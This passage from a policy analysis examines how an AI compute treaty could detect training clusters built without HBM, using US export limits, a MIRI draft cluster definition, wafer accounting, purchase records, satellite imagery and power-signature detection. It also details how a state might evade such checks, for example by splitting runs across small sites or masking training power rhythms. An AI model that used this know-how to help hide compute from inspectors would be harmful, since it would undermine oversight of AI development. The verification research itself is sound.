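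These limits ignore memory, so they cover HBM-free accelerators well, but they also let Nvidia design the H20. The H20's TPP is about 2,370 and its density about 2.9, just below the limits of 2,400 and 3.2, yet its memory bandwidth is higher than the H100's. In 2025 the government required Nvidia to get a license for the H20. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On that description, any chip with fast enough memory would need a license, including one that uses GDDR. That August, the government agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15 percent of the proceeds.

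In December 2024, BIS (2024) added a limit of 2 GB/s per square millimeter for HBM sold separately to the same category, 3A090. A GDDR7 chip with 112 GB/s would exceed this limit only if its package were smaller than 56 square millimeters, and real packages are about three times that size. LPDDR is also below the limit. BIS's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some American and allied exporters ship HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimeter, but the exception doesn't cover HBM3 or anything newer.

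BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip for export to China, instead of a likely refusal, if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth limit counts all DRAM connected to the chip, inside or outside its package, so it treats HBM, GDDR and LPDDR alike. If the chip reaches DRAM over a network, BIS counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, which exporters must report but BIS does not limit.

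BIS evidently chose the numbers to fit existing products. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* puts AMD's MI325X at a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. A US laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test samples from every shipment, and a company may export to China at most half the computing power it has sold to American customers in the same product. Tom's Hardware argues that small chipmakers would struggle to meet these conditions.

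The bandwidth limit doesn't count on-chip SRAM at all, as the table shows.

| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | At or above 4,800 TPP? | Below both January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | No | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | 6,700 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 8,060 | 1,800 | Yes | Yes |
| Groq 3 | 9,800 | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
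| WSE-3 | 250,000 | None on the wafer | Yes | No |

A Groq chip has about 156,000 GB/s of SRAM bandwidth, 24 times the DRAM limit, but it still passes because the limit doesn't count SRAM. The WSE-3 fails only because of its arithmetic speed. A treaty meant to restrict fast text generation for reinforcement learning should count SRAM bandwidth too, or rely on TPP alone, even though TPP understates what these chips can do.

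BIS also makes it easier for factories to export chips without HBM. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can prove otherwise, for example by certifying that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the 2025 text raises that limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An H100 has 80 billion, so two or three of these chips could match its transistor count. The higher limit makes sense while most AI chips use HBM, but in a treaty it would favor the chips that a memory check misses.

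The rules changed again in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted exports to data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, among others. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government had never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for remote access as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100-equivalents. The threshold applies to a data center or a group of linked ones and does not depend on memory. The law firm adds that BIS has narrowed the ways some chip designers' factories can overcome the presumption.

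### MIRI's covered chip cluster

A threshold of 758 H100-equivalents would be far too high for the MIRI draft. At 40 percent utilization, that many H100s could do 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice the level at which the draft bans training. Scher and colleagues set a much lower threshold, defining a "covered chip cluster" as any group of AI chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either total computing capacity (253,184 TPP) or accelerator memory (1,280 GB).

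The memory limit covers groups of chips that the computing limit misses. A hundred H20s count as only 15 H100-equivalents but have 9,600 GB of memory. At the card's slower official speed, 75 RTX 5090s stay below the computing limit but have 2,400 GB. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent secret distributed training.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. But the threshold applies to the total, so 30 office computers with ordinary 1-gigabit connections would exceed it.

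The next table applies the definition to several systems. It counts the RTX 5090 at its highest TPP, as the US rules do.

| System | H100-equivalents | Accelerator memory (GB) | Over the computing limit? | Over the memory limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 RTX 5090s | 6.8 | 512 | No | No |
| 60 RTX 5090s | 25 | 1,920 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 Crescent Islands, 160 GB each | About 1.8 | 1,440 | No | Yes |
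| One CS-3 with a WSE-3 wafer | 15.8 | 44 | No | No |
| One rack of 256 Groq chips | 159 | 128 | Yes | No |

The 60 gaming cards would count as only 13 H100-equivalents at the slower speed, so the treaty should copy the US practice of using the highest TPP. Under that rule, 38 RTX 5090s would reach the computing limit and 41 would reach the memory limit. Scher and colleagues argue that few individuals would cross the line, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000. At $5,000 each, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $190,000, which is too much for most hobbyists but not for a game studio.

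The CS-3 is a more serious gap, because it stays below both limits but can train a model stored outside the wafer. Fifteen CS-3s, each at a separate undeclared site, would together have enough computing power for the smaller run at 50 percent utilization, and each could handle a model much larger than the 80 billion parameters that fit in 1,280 GB. Counting every server's ordinary memory would close the gap, but it would also catch many small groups of GPUs. Requiring owners to declare every wafer-scale processor is simpler, since only one company sells them.

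### A combined rule

The rule below is one way to combine these measures. Its new numbers are first guesses, and Scher and colleagues describe many of theirs the same way.

1. Inspectors track HBM, and any other DRAM with similar bandwidth per square millimeter, from the factory to the server.
2. Makers of GDDR and LPDDR report each customer that buys more than 5 petabytes a year. Nobody tracks the individual chips.
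3. Every accelerator counts at the highest TPP that it can reach without skipping zeros, whatever memory it uses.
4. Sellers record any sale of more than 1 H100-equivalent to one customer.
5. Owners declare any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. They also declare a group above 1,280 GB of accelerator memory if it has more than 2 H100-equivalents, and every wafer-scale processor.
6. Machines form one group if each has a link faster than 25 gigabits per second, if they work together on an AI job, or if they are in one building and exceed 160 H100-equivalents in total.

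The draft's notes already ask governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent, which is three RTX 5090s. The minimum of 2 H100-equivalents in the fifth point exempts small offices that buy cards with a lot of slow memory. That much hardware would need 32 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP at 50 percent utilization. The 160 H100-equivalents in the sixth point could finish the same run in about six months at 40 percent utilization, so inspectors should know about a building with that much hardware even if its machines have slow links.

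### False alarms

Many owners of powerful graphics cards never train a language model. Game studios put the cards in artists' computers, film companies use them in render farms (rooms full of machines that draw a film's frames), and universities use them for simulations and small AI experiments.

| Owner | Equipment | MIRI definition | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game studio | 60 desktops with one RTX 5090 each, on an ordinary office network | Declare | Exempt |
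| Office | 100 laptops with 16 GB each | Unclear | Exempt |
| Small company | 9 Crescent Islands | Declare | Exempt |
| University laboratory | Two servers with 8 RTX PRO 6000s each and a fast link | Declare | Declare |
| Render farm | 1,000 RTX 5090s | Declare | Declare |

It is unclear whether the draft covers laptops, because its definition of AI chips includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. If the definition covered laptop processors, 81 laptops in one building could exceed the memory limit.

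The render farm is a false alarm in that its owner isn't training AI, but its hardware could be used for that. A thousand RTX 5090s at 40 percent utilization could perform 7×10^23 FLOP in 100 days. The university's 16 cards are much less worrying, but they have 1,536 GB of memory in total and a fast link, and a secret project's site could look the same.

Drafters can lighten the duties of these owners without exempting them. Under the MIRI draft, governments register every covered cluster within 120 days and update the list every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before anyone moves the chips, and a broken card counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Small clusters may also have to move to a larger data center, where their owners would use them remotely. Those duties are reasonable for a large data center, but a laboratory with two servers could register once a year and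 accept an occasional visit. The full duties could start at 160 H100-equivalents.

A treaty could also exempt certain uses, as BIS's November rule does for commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. It could exempt rendering, for example, but a render farm can switch to AI training without buying new chips. An exemption by purpose would therefore need more checking than one by size.

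### What the combined rule would miss

The most obvious gap is that a project could spread over many small sites. A site with 37 RTX 5090s stays below both limits, and about 37 of these sites would have enough cards for a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. The project might need two or three times as many sites, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the losses from synchronizing rarely. Each site could hold only about 74 billion parameters, but that is enough for a useful model. Lowering the limits would force the project to use more sites, but the rules would then also cover more laboratories and studios. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find, and they chose a limit of 16 partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce.

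The rule would also miss accelerators that a government bought before the treaty and never declared. Sales records would help only if sellers had kept them, and sellers usually don't know where a card goes after its first buyer. The sales rule wouldn't cover chips made at an undeclared factory at all. Inspectors would have to find both kinds of chip by looking for the clusters that use them.

Server memory, which programs such as MegaTrain rely on, is a smaller gap in the rules. The 1,280 GB limit doesn't count it, but the computing limit still applies, so a single site would take years to finish a large training run.

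### Updating the limits

US limits have lasted one to two years before a new chip made them look outdated. The Congressional Research Service describes how Nvidia and AMD designed chips just below each threshold. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, an account of the 2023 rules by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, mentions press reports that BIS would update them at least once a year. A treaty body should plan to review its limits on a similar schedule, and also whenever a company announces a new kind of memory or somebody trains a large model without HBM.

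A cluster limit is harder to design around than a chip limit. A chip with a TPP of 4,799 escapes a chip limit of 4,800, but it adds almost as much to a cluster's total as a chip at the limit would. Drafters should therefore use chip limits mainly to decide which sales to record, and cluster totals to decide what owners must declare.

A fixed cluster limit will protect less as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, keeping the same protection would require cutting the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years, which is less than two RTX 5090s. They propose restricting AI research partly to prevent this. Faster chips also make the existing limit easier to reach, and two of Nvidia's Rubin chips already exceed it at their 8-bit speed. A treaty body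 couldn't both raise the limit to spare ordinary buyers and lower it to keep up with algorithms.

The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the size limit immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each council member has a veto, and the first members would be the United States and China. Quick changes are useful because buyers stockpile when they know a limit is coming, as Chinese companies did before the HBM controls. But either country could veto a change that brought its own chips under the rule, so the treaty should at least require the yearly review to publish its recommendation before the council votes.

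## Finding HBM-free clusters through wafers, networking and power

The combined rule would miss accelerators that a government bought before the treaty and chips made in an undeclared factory. Inspectors would have to find both without HBM to trace. But every cluster's chips are made from logic wafers, and its owner has to buy a building to house them and equipment to connect and power them. Each of these steps leaves evidence, and inefficient hardware usually leaves more.

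### Checking wafers against chips

Inspectors at a logic factory would begin with wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production. A wafer takes roughly three months to finish, so they could check two equations every quarter:

Wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

Wafers finished × dies per wafer × yield = chips shipped + increase in chips in stock

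If the right side of either equation is too small, some wafers or chips are unaccounted for. Chip designers do the same multiplication to plan budgets. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (2026) uses it to predict how many working chips a given sum will buy.

The number of dies per wafer is a matter of geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is

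Dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term removes the dies that the round edge cuts off. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) reports that IMEC, a Belgian research center, fits 75 dies of 24 by 28 mm on a 300 mm wafer. The formula gives 79, which is slightly too high because factories also leave an unused ring, 3 to 5 mm wide, around the edge. Reducing the formula's results by the same proportion gives about 66 dies per wafer for the RTX 5090, at 750 mm² each, and about 60 for the H100.

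Yield is much harder to predict. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026), a report on a chip for a particle detector, gives a range of 30 to over 80 percent for viable commercial yields, depending on the chip's design and size. The detector chip's engineers expected more than 90 percent of their dies to work fully, based on similar chips made with the same process, but got 86 percent.

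Large dies make the problem worse, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. Engineers often estimate yield as

Yield = (1 + A × D ÷ c)^−c

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and c describes how much the defects cluster. With D at 0.10 and c at 3, about 51 percent of RTX 5090 dies would work. If D were 0.12 instead, about 46 percent would, which means 11 percent fewer good chips from the same wafers. An inspector who relied on an estimate of D could therefore overlook a tenth of a factory's large chips.

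Counting good dies is better than estimating how many there are. Factories test every die before packaging it, so inspectors could take the number of good dies from the test machines and count the rejects before anyone destroys them. They would need a separate definition of a good die for each product, since graphics card makers sell some partly faulty dies in cheaper cards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests three further checks on a factory's reported output: instruments on the production machines, records of the materials it buys, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the site. Nuclear arms inspectors already use close equivalents.

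### Wafers for the two reference runs

The next table converts the chip counts for both reference runs into wafers, assuming a 50 percent yield for the H100 and the RTX 5090 and counting each WSE-3 as one wafer. The last column compares the larger run with a year's output of 3 million wafers on 3- to 5-nanometer processes.

| | Chips for 10^24 FLOP | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 10^24 FLOP | Wafers for 10^27 FLOP | Share of a year's output, 10^27 FLOP |
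|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 293 | 30 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| RTX 5090 | 920 to 2,760 | 33 | 28 to 84 | 28,000 to 84,000 | 0.9 to 2.8% |
| WSE-3 | 12 to 185 | 1 | 12 to 185 | 12,000 to 185,000 | 0.4 to 6% |

At 80 percent yield, the H100 and RTX 5090 would need over a third fewer wafers, and at 30 percent they would need two thirds more. The 3 million wafers is a rough guess, but it is at least the right order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 12 percent of advanced logic dies in 2025. Twelve percent of 3 million wafers is 360,000, enough for about 11 million dies the size of an H100's. Koopmanschap and Barten use a total of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide.

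Wafer accounting has little chance of catching the smaller run. In the worst case on gaming cards, that run would take 84 wafers, or about 15 minutes of world output.

The larger run is a better target, and the extra wafers needed to train without HBM make it easier for inspectors to find. An RTX 5090 die does less than a quarter as much 16-bit arithmetic per square millimeter as an H100 die, so a government making similar chips in secret would have to divert three to eight times as many wafers. Inspectors should notice tens of thousands of missing wafers if they count dies, but they might not if they only estimate yield, because an 11 percent error on the 360,000 wafers used for leading AI chips is about 40,000 wafers.

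But advanced logic factories also make chips for phones and PCs. According to Epoch AI, the four big designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in 2025, measured by value. An inspector in an HBM factory would therefore see almost only parts for AI chips. In an advanced logic factory, about seven of every eight wafers are for other products, and inspectors would need to know what each product is. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 use the same die, so inspectors couldn't tell from a wafer count which card a die ended up in.

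Inspectors would naturally start with TSMC, which has most of the world's 3-nanometer capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. They would also have to reconcile wafers at older factories, including Chinese ones, because Dongfang Suanxin makes its HBM-free DF1000 on a 14-nanometer process. An older process packs less arithmetic into each square millimeter, so a project using it would again need more wafers.

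A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could covertly build one for leading AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change if the computing power needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, but they also expect such a factory to remain easier to find than the cluster it supplies.

### Why graphics cards escape the wafer check

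Wafer accounting finds chips that leave a factory without a record, but gaming cards are recorded. Nvidia orders the wafers openly and card makers ship the products to shops, so both equations balance even if a government later buys a thousand of the cards and trains a model on them. The accounts also can't cover cards sold before the treaty.

Baker's scheme has the same gap. It covers cutting-edge chips made for AI, and Baker notes that it would work only if ordinary commercial chips offered no loophole. Excluding consumer cards is understandable, since tracking every gamer's PC would be unreasonable. But it means that most of the protection Baker describes, including at least five layers of defense against chips at secret locations, wouldn't apply to a cluster of RTX 5090s.

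Only Cerebras sells wafer-scale processors, so inspectors could number each one and check where it is, as they would with a missile. Twelve WSE-3s would be a negligible share of TSMC's output, but Cerebras should notice from its own records if they were missing.

### What purchase records can show

A government that makes no chips has to buy them, along with servers, switches and power equipment. The two reference runs require very different purchases. The figures below assume servers with eight RTX 5090s and one 400-gigabit network connection each, switches with 64 ports, and a network that lets servers communicate at full speed in groups of up to about 65,000. They exclude the slower links between groups.

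| | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090s | 920 to 2,760 | 0.92 to 2.8 million |
| Servers | 115 to 345 | 115,000 to 345,000 |
| Network switches | 6 to 17 | 9,000 to 27,000 |
| Optical modules | Up to 1,400 | Up to 2 million |
| Power equipment | For 0.76 to 2.3 MW | For 0.76 to 2.3 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 million to $22 million | $7 billion to $22 billion |

An optical module turns electrical signals into light so that data can travel through glass fiber. Each link needs one at both ends, unless it is short enough for copper cable. The larger run needs more switches and modules per server because connecting that many servers takes an extra layer of switches.

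Network equipment is a poor way to tell an HBM-free cluster from any other. Servers with H100s usually have one network connection per chip, so 293 H100s would need about 14 switches, which is within the range the gaming cards would need. Training that exchanges less data between sites would need even less equipment. The orders for the smaller run would look like those of a medium-sized company renewing its office network. An order for 9,000 fast switches would stand out, because few buyers need that many.

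*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes monitoring customs data. If a region suddenly imported far more high-performance GPUs than its declared data centers needed, inspectors would ask why. This should work for chips that only data centers buy. But shops import gaming cards all the time, and demand jumps whenever a new model comes out, so inspectors have no clear baseline for them. Inspectors would miss a few thousand extra cards but would probably notice a million.

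Customs records also don't show where graphics cards go after they enter a country. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American program in which officials check the buyers of exported military equipment before and after shipment. A treaty body could do the same for a sample of bulk orders of graphics cards, starting with little-known customers. A visit would show, for example, whether cards ordered for a game studio are in its computers.

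Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to report unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already do for suspected money laundering. One money laundering report in the early 2010s helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. This method would work better for detecting projects run by companies than by governments, which can fund them from their own budgets.

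Power equipment is the least specific evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips, and that their suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites. But hospitals, factories and cold stores also buy transformers, diesel generators and chillers. Orders for 2 MW of such equipment are routine, while orders for a gigawatt are rare and take years to fill.

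The best test of purchase records so far covers leading AI chips, which are much easier to trace than gaming cards. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is still more than three times the 293,000 H100s that the larger run would need. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for graphics cards, which have millions of owners.

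Purchase records can therefore show that somebody bought a suspicious amount of hardware, and roughly when, but not what the hardware is doing.

### Finding the building

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) estimates that sites nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable above about 10 MW, which it equates with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detection above this size is primarily by satellite, and it falls off sharply for smaller sites.

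Cooling explains most of the drop. A 10 MW site needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place because the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 m². In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. At 1 MW, a data center can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the cluster fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

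The 10 MW figure comes from a single test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who ran a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) on known data centers. It found every site above 10 MW and missed all four sites below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. With so few small sites, the test doesn't show exactly where the classifier starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this, and add that intelligence agencies may do better than public research. The detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, which matter a great deal when searching a whole country.

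Finding large sites is already harder than the classifier's results suggest. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. It usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, databases or social media before it studies the images. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. It acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW are missing and could add up to a lot of computing power. Some large buildings are also hard to recognize, such as Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

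Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power accurately. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

### What 10 MW means for less efficient chips

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs, so their limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents doesn't apply to gaming cards. Their limit in megawatts does, because cooling equipment has to remove the same amount of heat per megawatt whichever chips use the power. The table shows how much hardware fits in a 10 MW site and how much training the site could do in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. It uses the same power figures as the earlier cost estimates.

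| | Chips in 10 MW | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (HBM) | 4,000 | 16,200 | 5.5×10^25 |
| H100 (HBM) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.4×10^25 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (GDDR) | 11,700 | 5,900 | 2.0×10^25 |
| WSE-3 (SRAM) | 280 | 4,400 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Crescent Island (LPDDR) | 20,000 | 4,000 | 1.4×10^25 |
| RTX 5090 (GDDR) | 12,200 | 2,600 | 8.9×10^24 |

A cluster of RTX 5090s becomes visible at about a quarter of the computing power at which an H100 cluster does. This helps inspectors, but an RTX 5090 site just below 10 MW could still complete the smaller run almost nine times in 100 days.

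A site using Rubin, one of the newest HBM chips, can have more than six times the computing power of an RTX 5090 site before it reaches 10 MW. An analyst who has measured a site's power use therefore can't work out its computing power without knowing which chips it uses. When the chips are unknown, Epoch AI usually assumes that a company uses the ones it is known to have bought. For a secret cluster of gaming cards, this assumption would overestimate the computing power, a safer mistake for an inspector than underestimating it.

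All of these methods work less well if the owner tries to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. That many H100s would draw roughly 10 to 100 MW. A 100 MW site full of RTX 5090s could do about 9×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less than a tenth of the larger run. The same site with H100s could do a third of that run.

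Electricity records are a second way to look for sites. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers use nearly the same amount of power day and night. But so do many other customers, including smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW. A flat load of 10 MW therefore narrows the search but doesn't show that a site is a data center. At 1 MW, the candidates include hospitals, hotels and cold stores, and there are between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centers of at least that size worldwide.

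Inspecting every data center above 0.1 MW isn't realistic. There are an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, carried out about 2,900 inspections a year around 2020, according to Baker. At that rate, visiting each data center once would take three to ten years. The estimate doesn't include hospitals and other buildings that look like data centers from outside.

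### What a training run looks like on a power meter

After choosing a suspicious site, inspectors need to know what its machines are doing. Training's power draw has a rhythm that other work usually lacks. The chips compute together at high power, draw less while they exchange gradients, then start the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as repeating about once a second, with power dropping by around 30 percent during each exchange.

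They wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and tested it on simulated power data for a whole data center. It detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings per second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, the detection rate fell to 33 percent. Many utility meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, so inspectors would have to install their own.

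A 1 percent false alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent site would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues combine the evidence over time, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent per site per day. Even when they simulated an operator trying to hide the training, the program detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In a small real training experiment, the two most effective ways of hiding the rhythm raised the computing needed by 93 to 267 percent.

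These results are encouraging, but the data are synthetic, and the group devised its own model of inference, which hasn't been compared with measurements. Real training steps can also be much slower than the simulation assumes. DeepSeek-V3's took 19.9 seconds, while the simulated cycles last about 0.7 to 2 seconds. The chips may also show faster rhythms within each step, but inspectors should plan to search for slow cycles too, which means recording for longer.

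HBM-free clusters may be easier to recognize from their power use. Their slow links make data exchanges take longer, so the low-power part of each cycle should last longer and stand out more. In the earlier example of 32 gaming cards splitting one layer, the cards spent only 19 percent of their time computing. Nobody seems to have measured the power draw of such a cluster, so this is a prediction.

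Measurements on a real chip support the basic idea. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI calculations with 97 percent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. The optimizer step was the clearest sign of training. The chip mostly waits for memory during this step, so it draws less current. The step should last longer and be easier to spot on a chip with slower memory, but the experiment included only an H200, which has HBM. The non-AI samples were mathematical routines such as sorting and included no rendering or mining. The inference samples covered reading prompts but not generating text.

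Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be distinguished from other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and rendering, which is the comparison that matters most for gaming cards. They recorded power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second from nine types of Nvidia GPU, including the RTX 5090. The 1,404 runs included 36 of cryptocurrency mining and 36 of rendering or video processing. A classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training.

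That classifier would help inspectors check the render farms that the combined rule covers, but they would wrongly suspect about 30 of every 1,000 honest farms they checked once. The results also carried over poorly between consumer cards and data-center chips. Classifiers trained on one of the three consumer cards often got fewer than half of the data-center samples right, so inspectors would need training examples from the same kind of card they were checking.

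The method also uses readings from inside the GPU. Inspectors would have to trust the machine that reports them, which is difficult if they suspect its owner. An external meter avoids that problem, but it measures only power and has to be on site.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would probably be difficult to distinguish workloads by power use alone against a determined state. The 2026 results are better than they expected, at least for training that runs in step across many chips. But these results don't help find clusters, because inspectors can use them only at sites they already know about.

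### Which run would inspectors find?

The next table combines the evidence for a project that uses RTX 5090s.

| Evidence | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer accounts | None, since the cards are legal products | None for existing cards, strong if the government makes new chips in secret |
| Purchases | Weak, similar to a large game studio's | Strong, for both the cards and the power equipment |
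| Satellite images | Weak, well below 10 MW | Strong, up to 230 times the 10 MW limit |
| Electricity records | Weak, similar to a hospital's | Strong |
| Power pattern | Strong, but only after inspectors find the site | Strong |
| Probably found? | No, unless somebody reports it | Yes, probably before training starts |

Inspectors would probably find the larger run during construction. Epoch AI uses free, low-resolution satellite images to see when builders clear the land, and a site of hundreds of megawatts takes far longer to build than the 100 days of training. If low-communication methods let a government divide the run among sites just under 10 MW, it would have to equip, power and staff 76 to 230 of them if it used gaming cards, compared with 29 if it used H100s.

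The smaller run would most likely escape every technical check. Its cards are legal, its orders are unremarkable, and its building could be mistaken for a supermarket. Combining weak evidence helps a little. If a purchase record, an electricity bill and a satellite image each had a 10 percent chance of exposing the project, and the three were independent, the combined chance would be 27 percent. But they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that hides its project well lowers all three chances at once.

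The remaining way to find hidden clusters is through people who know about them. Baker examined how the IAEA came to investigate secret nuclear sites in four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had unusual powers after the Gulf War. Its routine inspections did not provide the main lead in any of these cases, even though nuclear plants are far larger and more distinctive than a room full of graphics cards. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying and protecting whistleblowers, and cite an American program that awarded $83 million to three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch.

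A tip is useful only if inspectors may act on it. Under its older agreements, the IAEA could in practice demand a special inspection only when it already had credible evidence of a violation, so it rarely demanded one. The newer Additional Protocols require much less evidence. An AI treaty would need a similarly low standard, because the evidence against a small cluster will usually be weak, something like an odd electricity bill and a report from a worried electrician.

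Satellites start to help find clusters at a training size between the two reference runs. A 100-day run on RTX 5090s reaches 10 MW somewhere between 4×10^24 and 1.3×10^25 FLOP, depending on utilization, while one on H100s reaches it at about 3.4×10^25 FLOP. A government that took a year instead of 100 days could fit 3.65 times as much training under the same 10 MW limit, but its electricians and accountants would have another nine months in which they could reveal the project.
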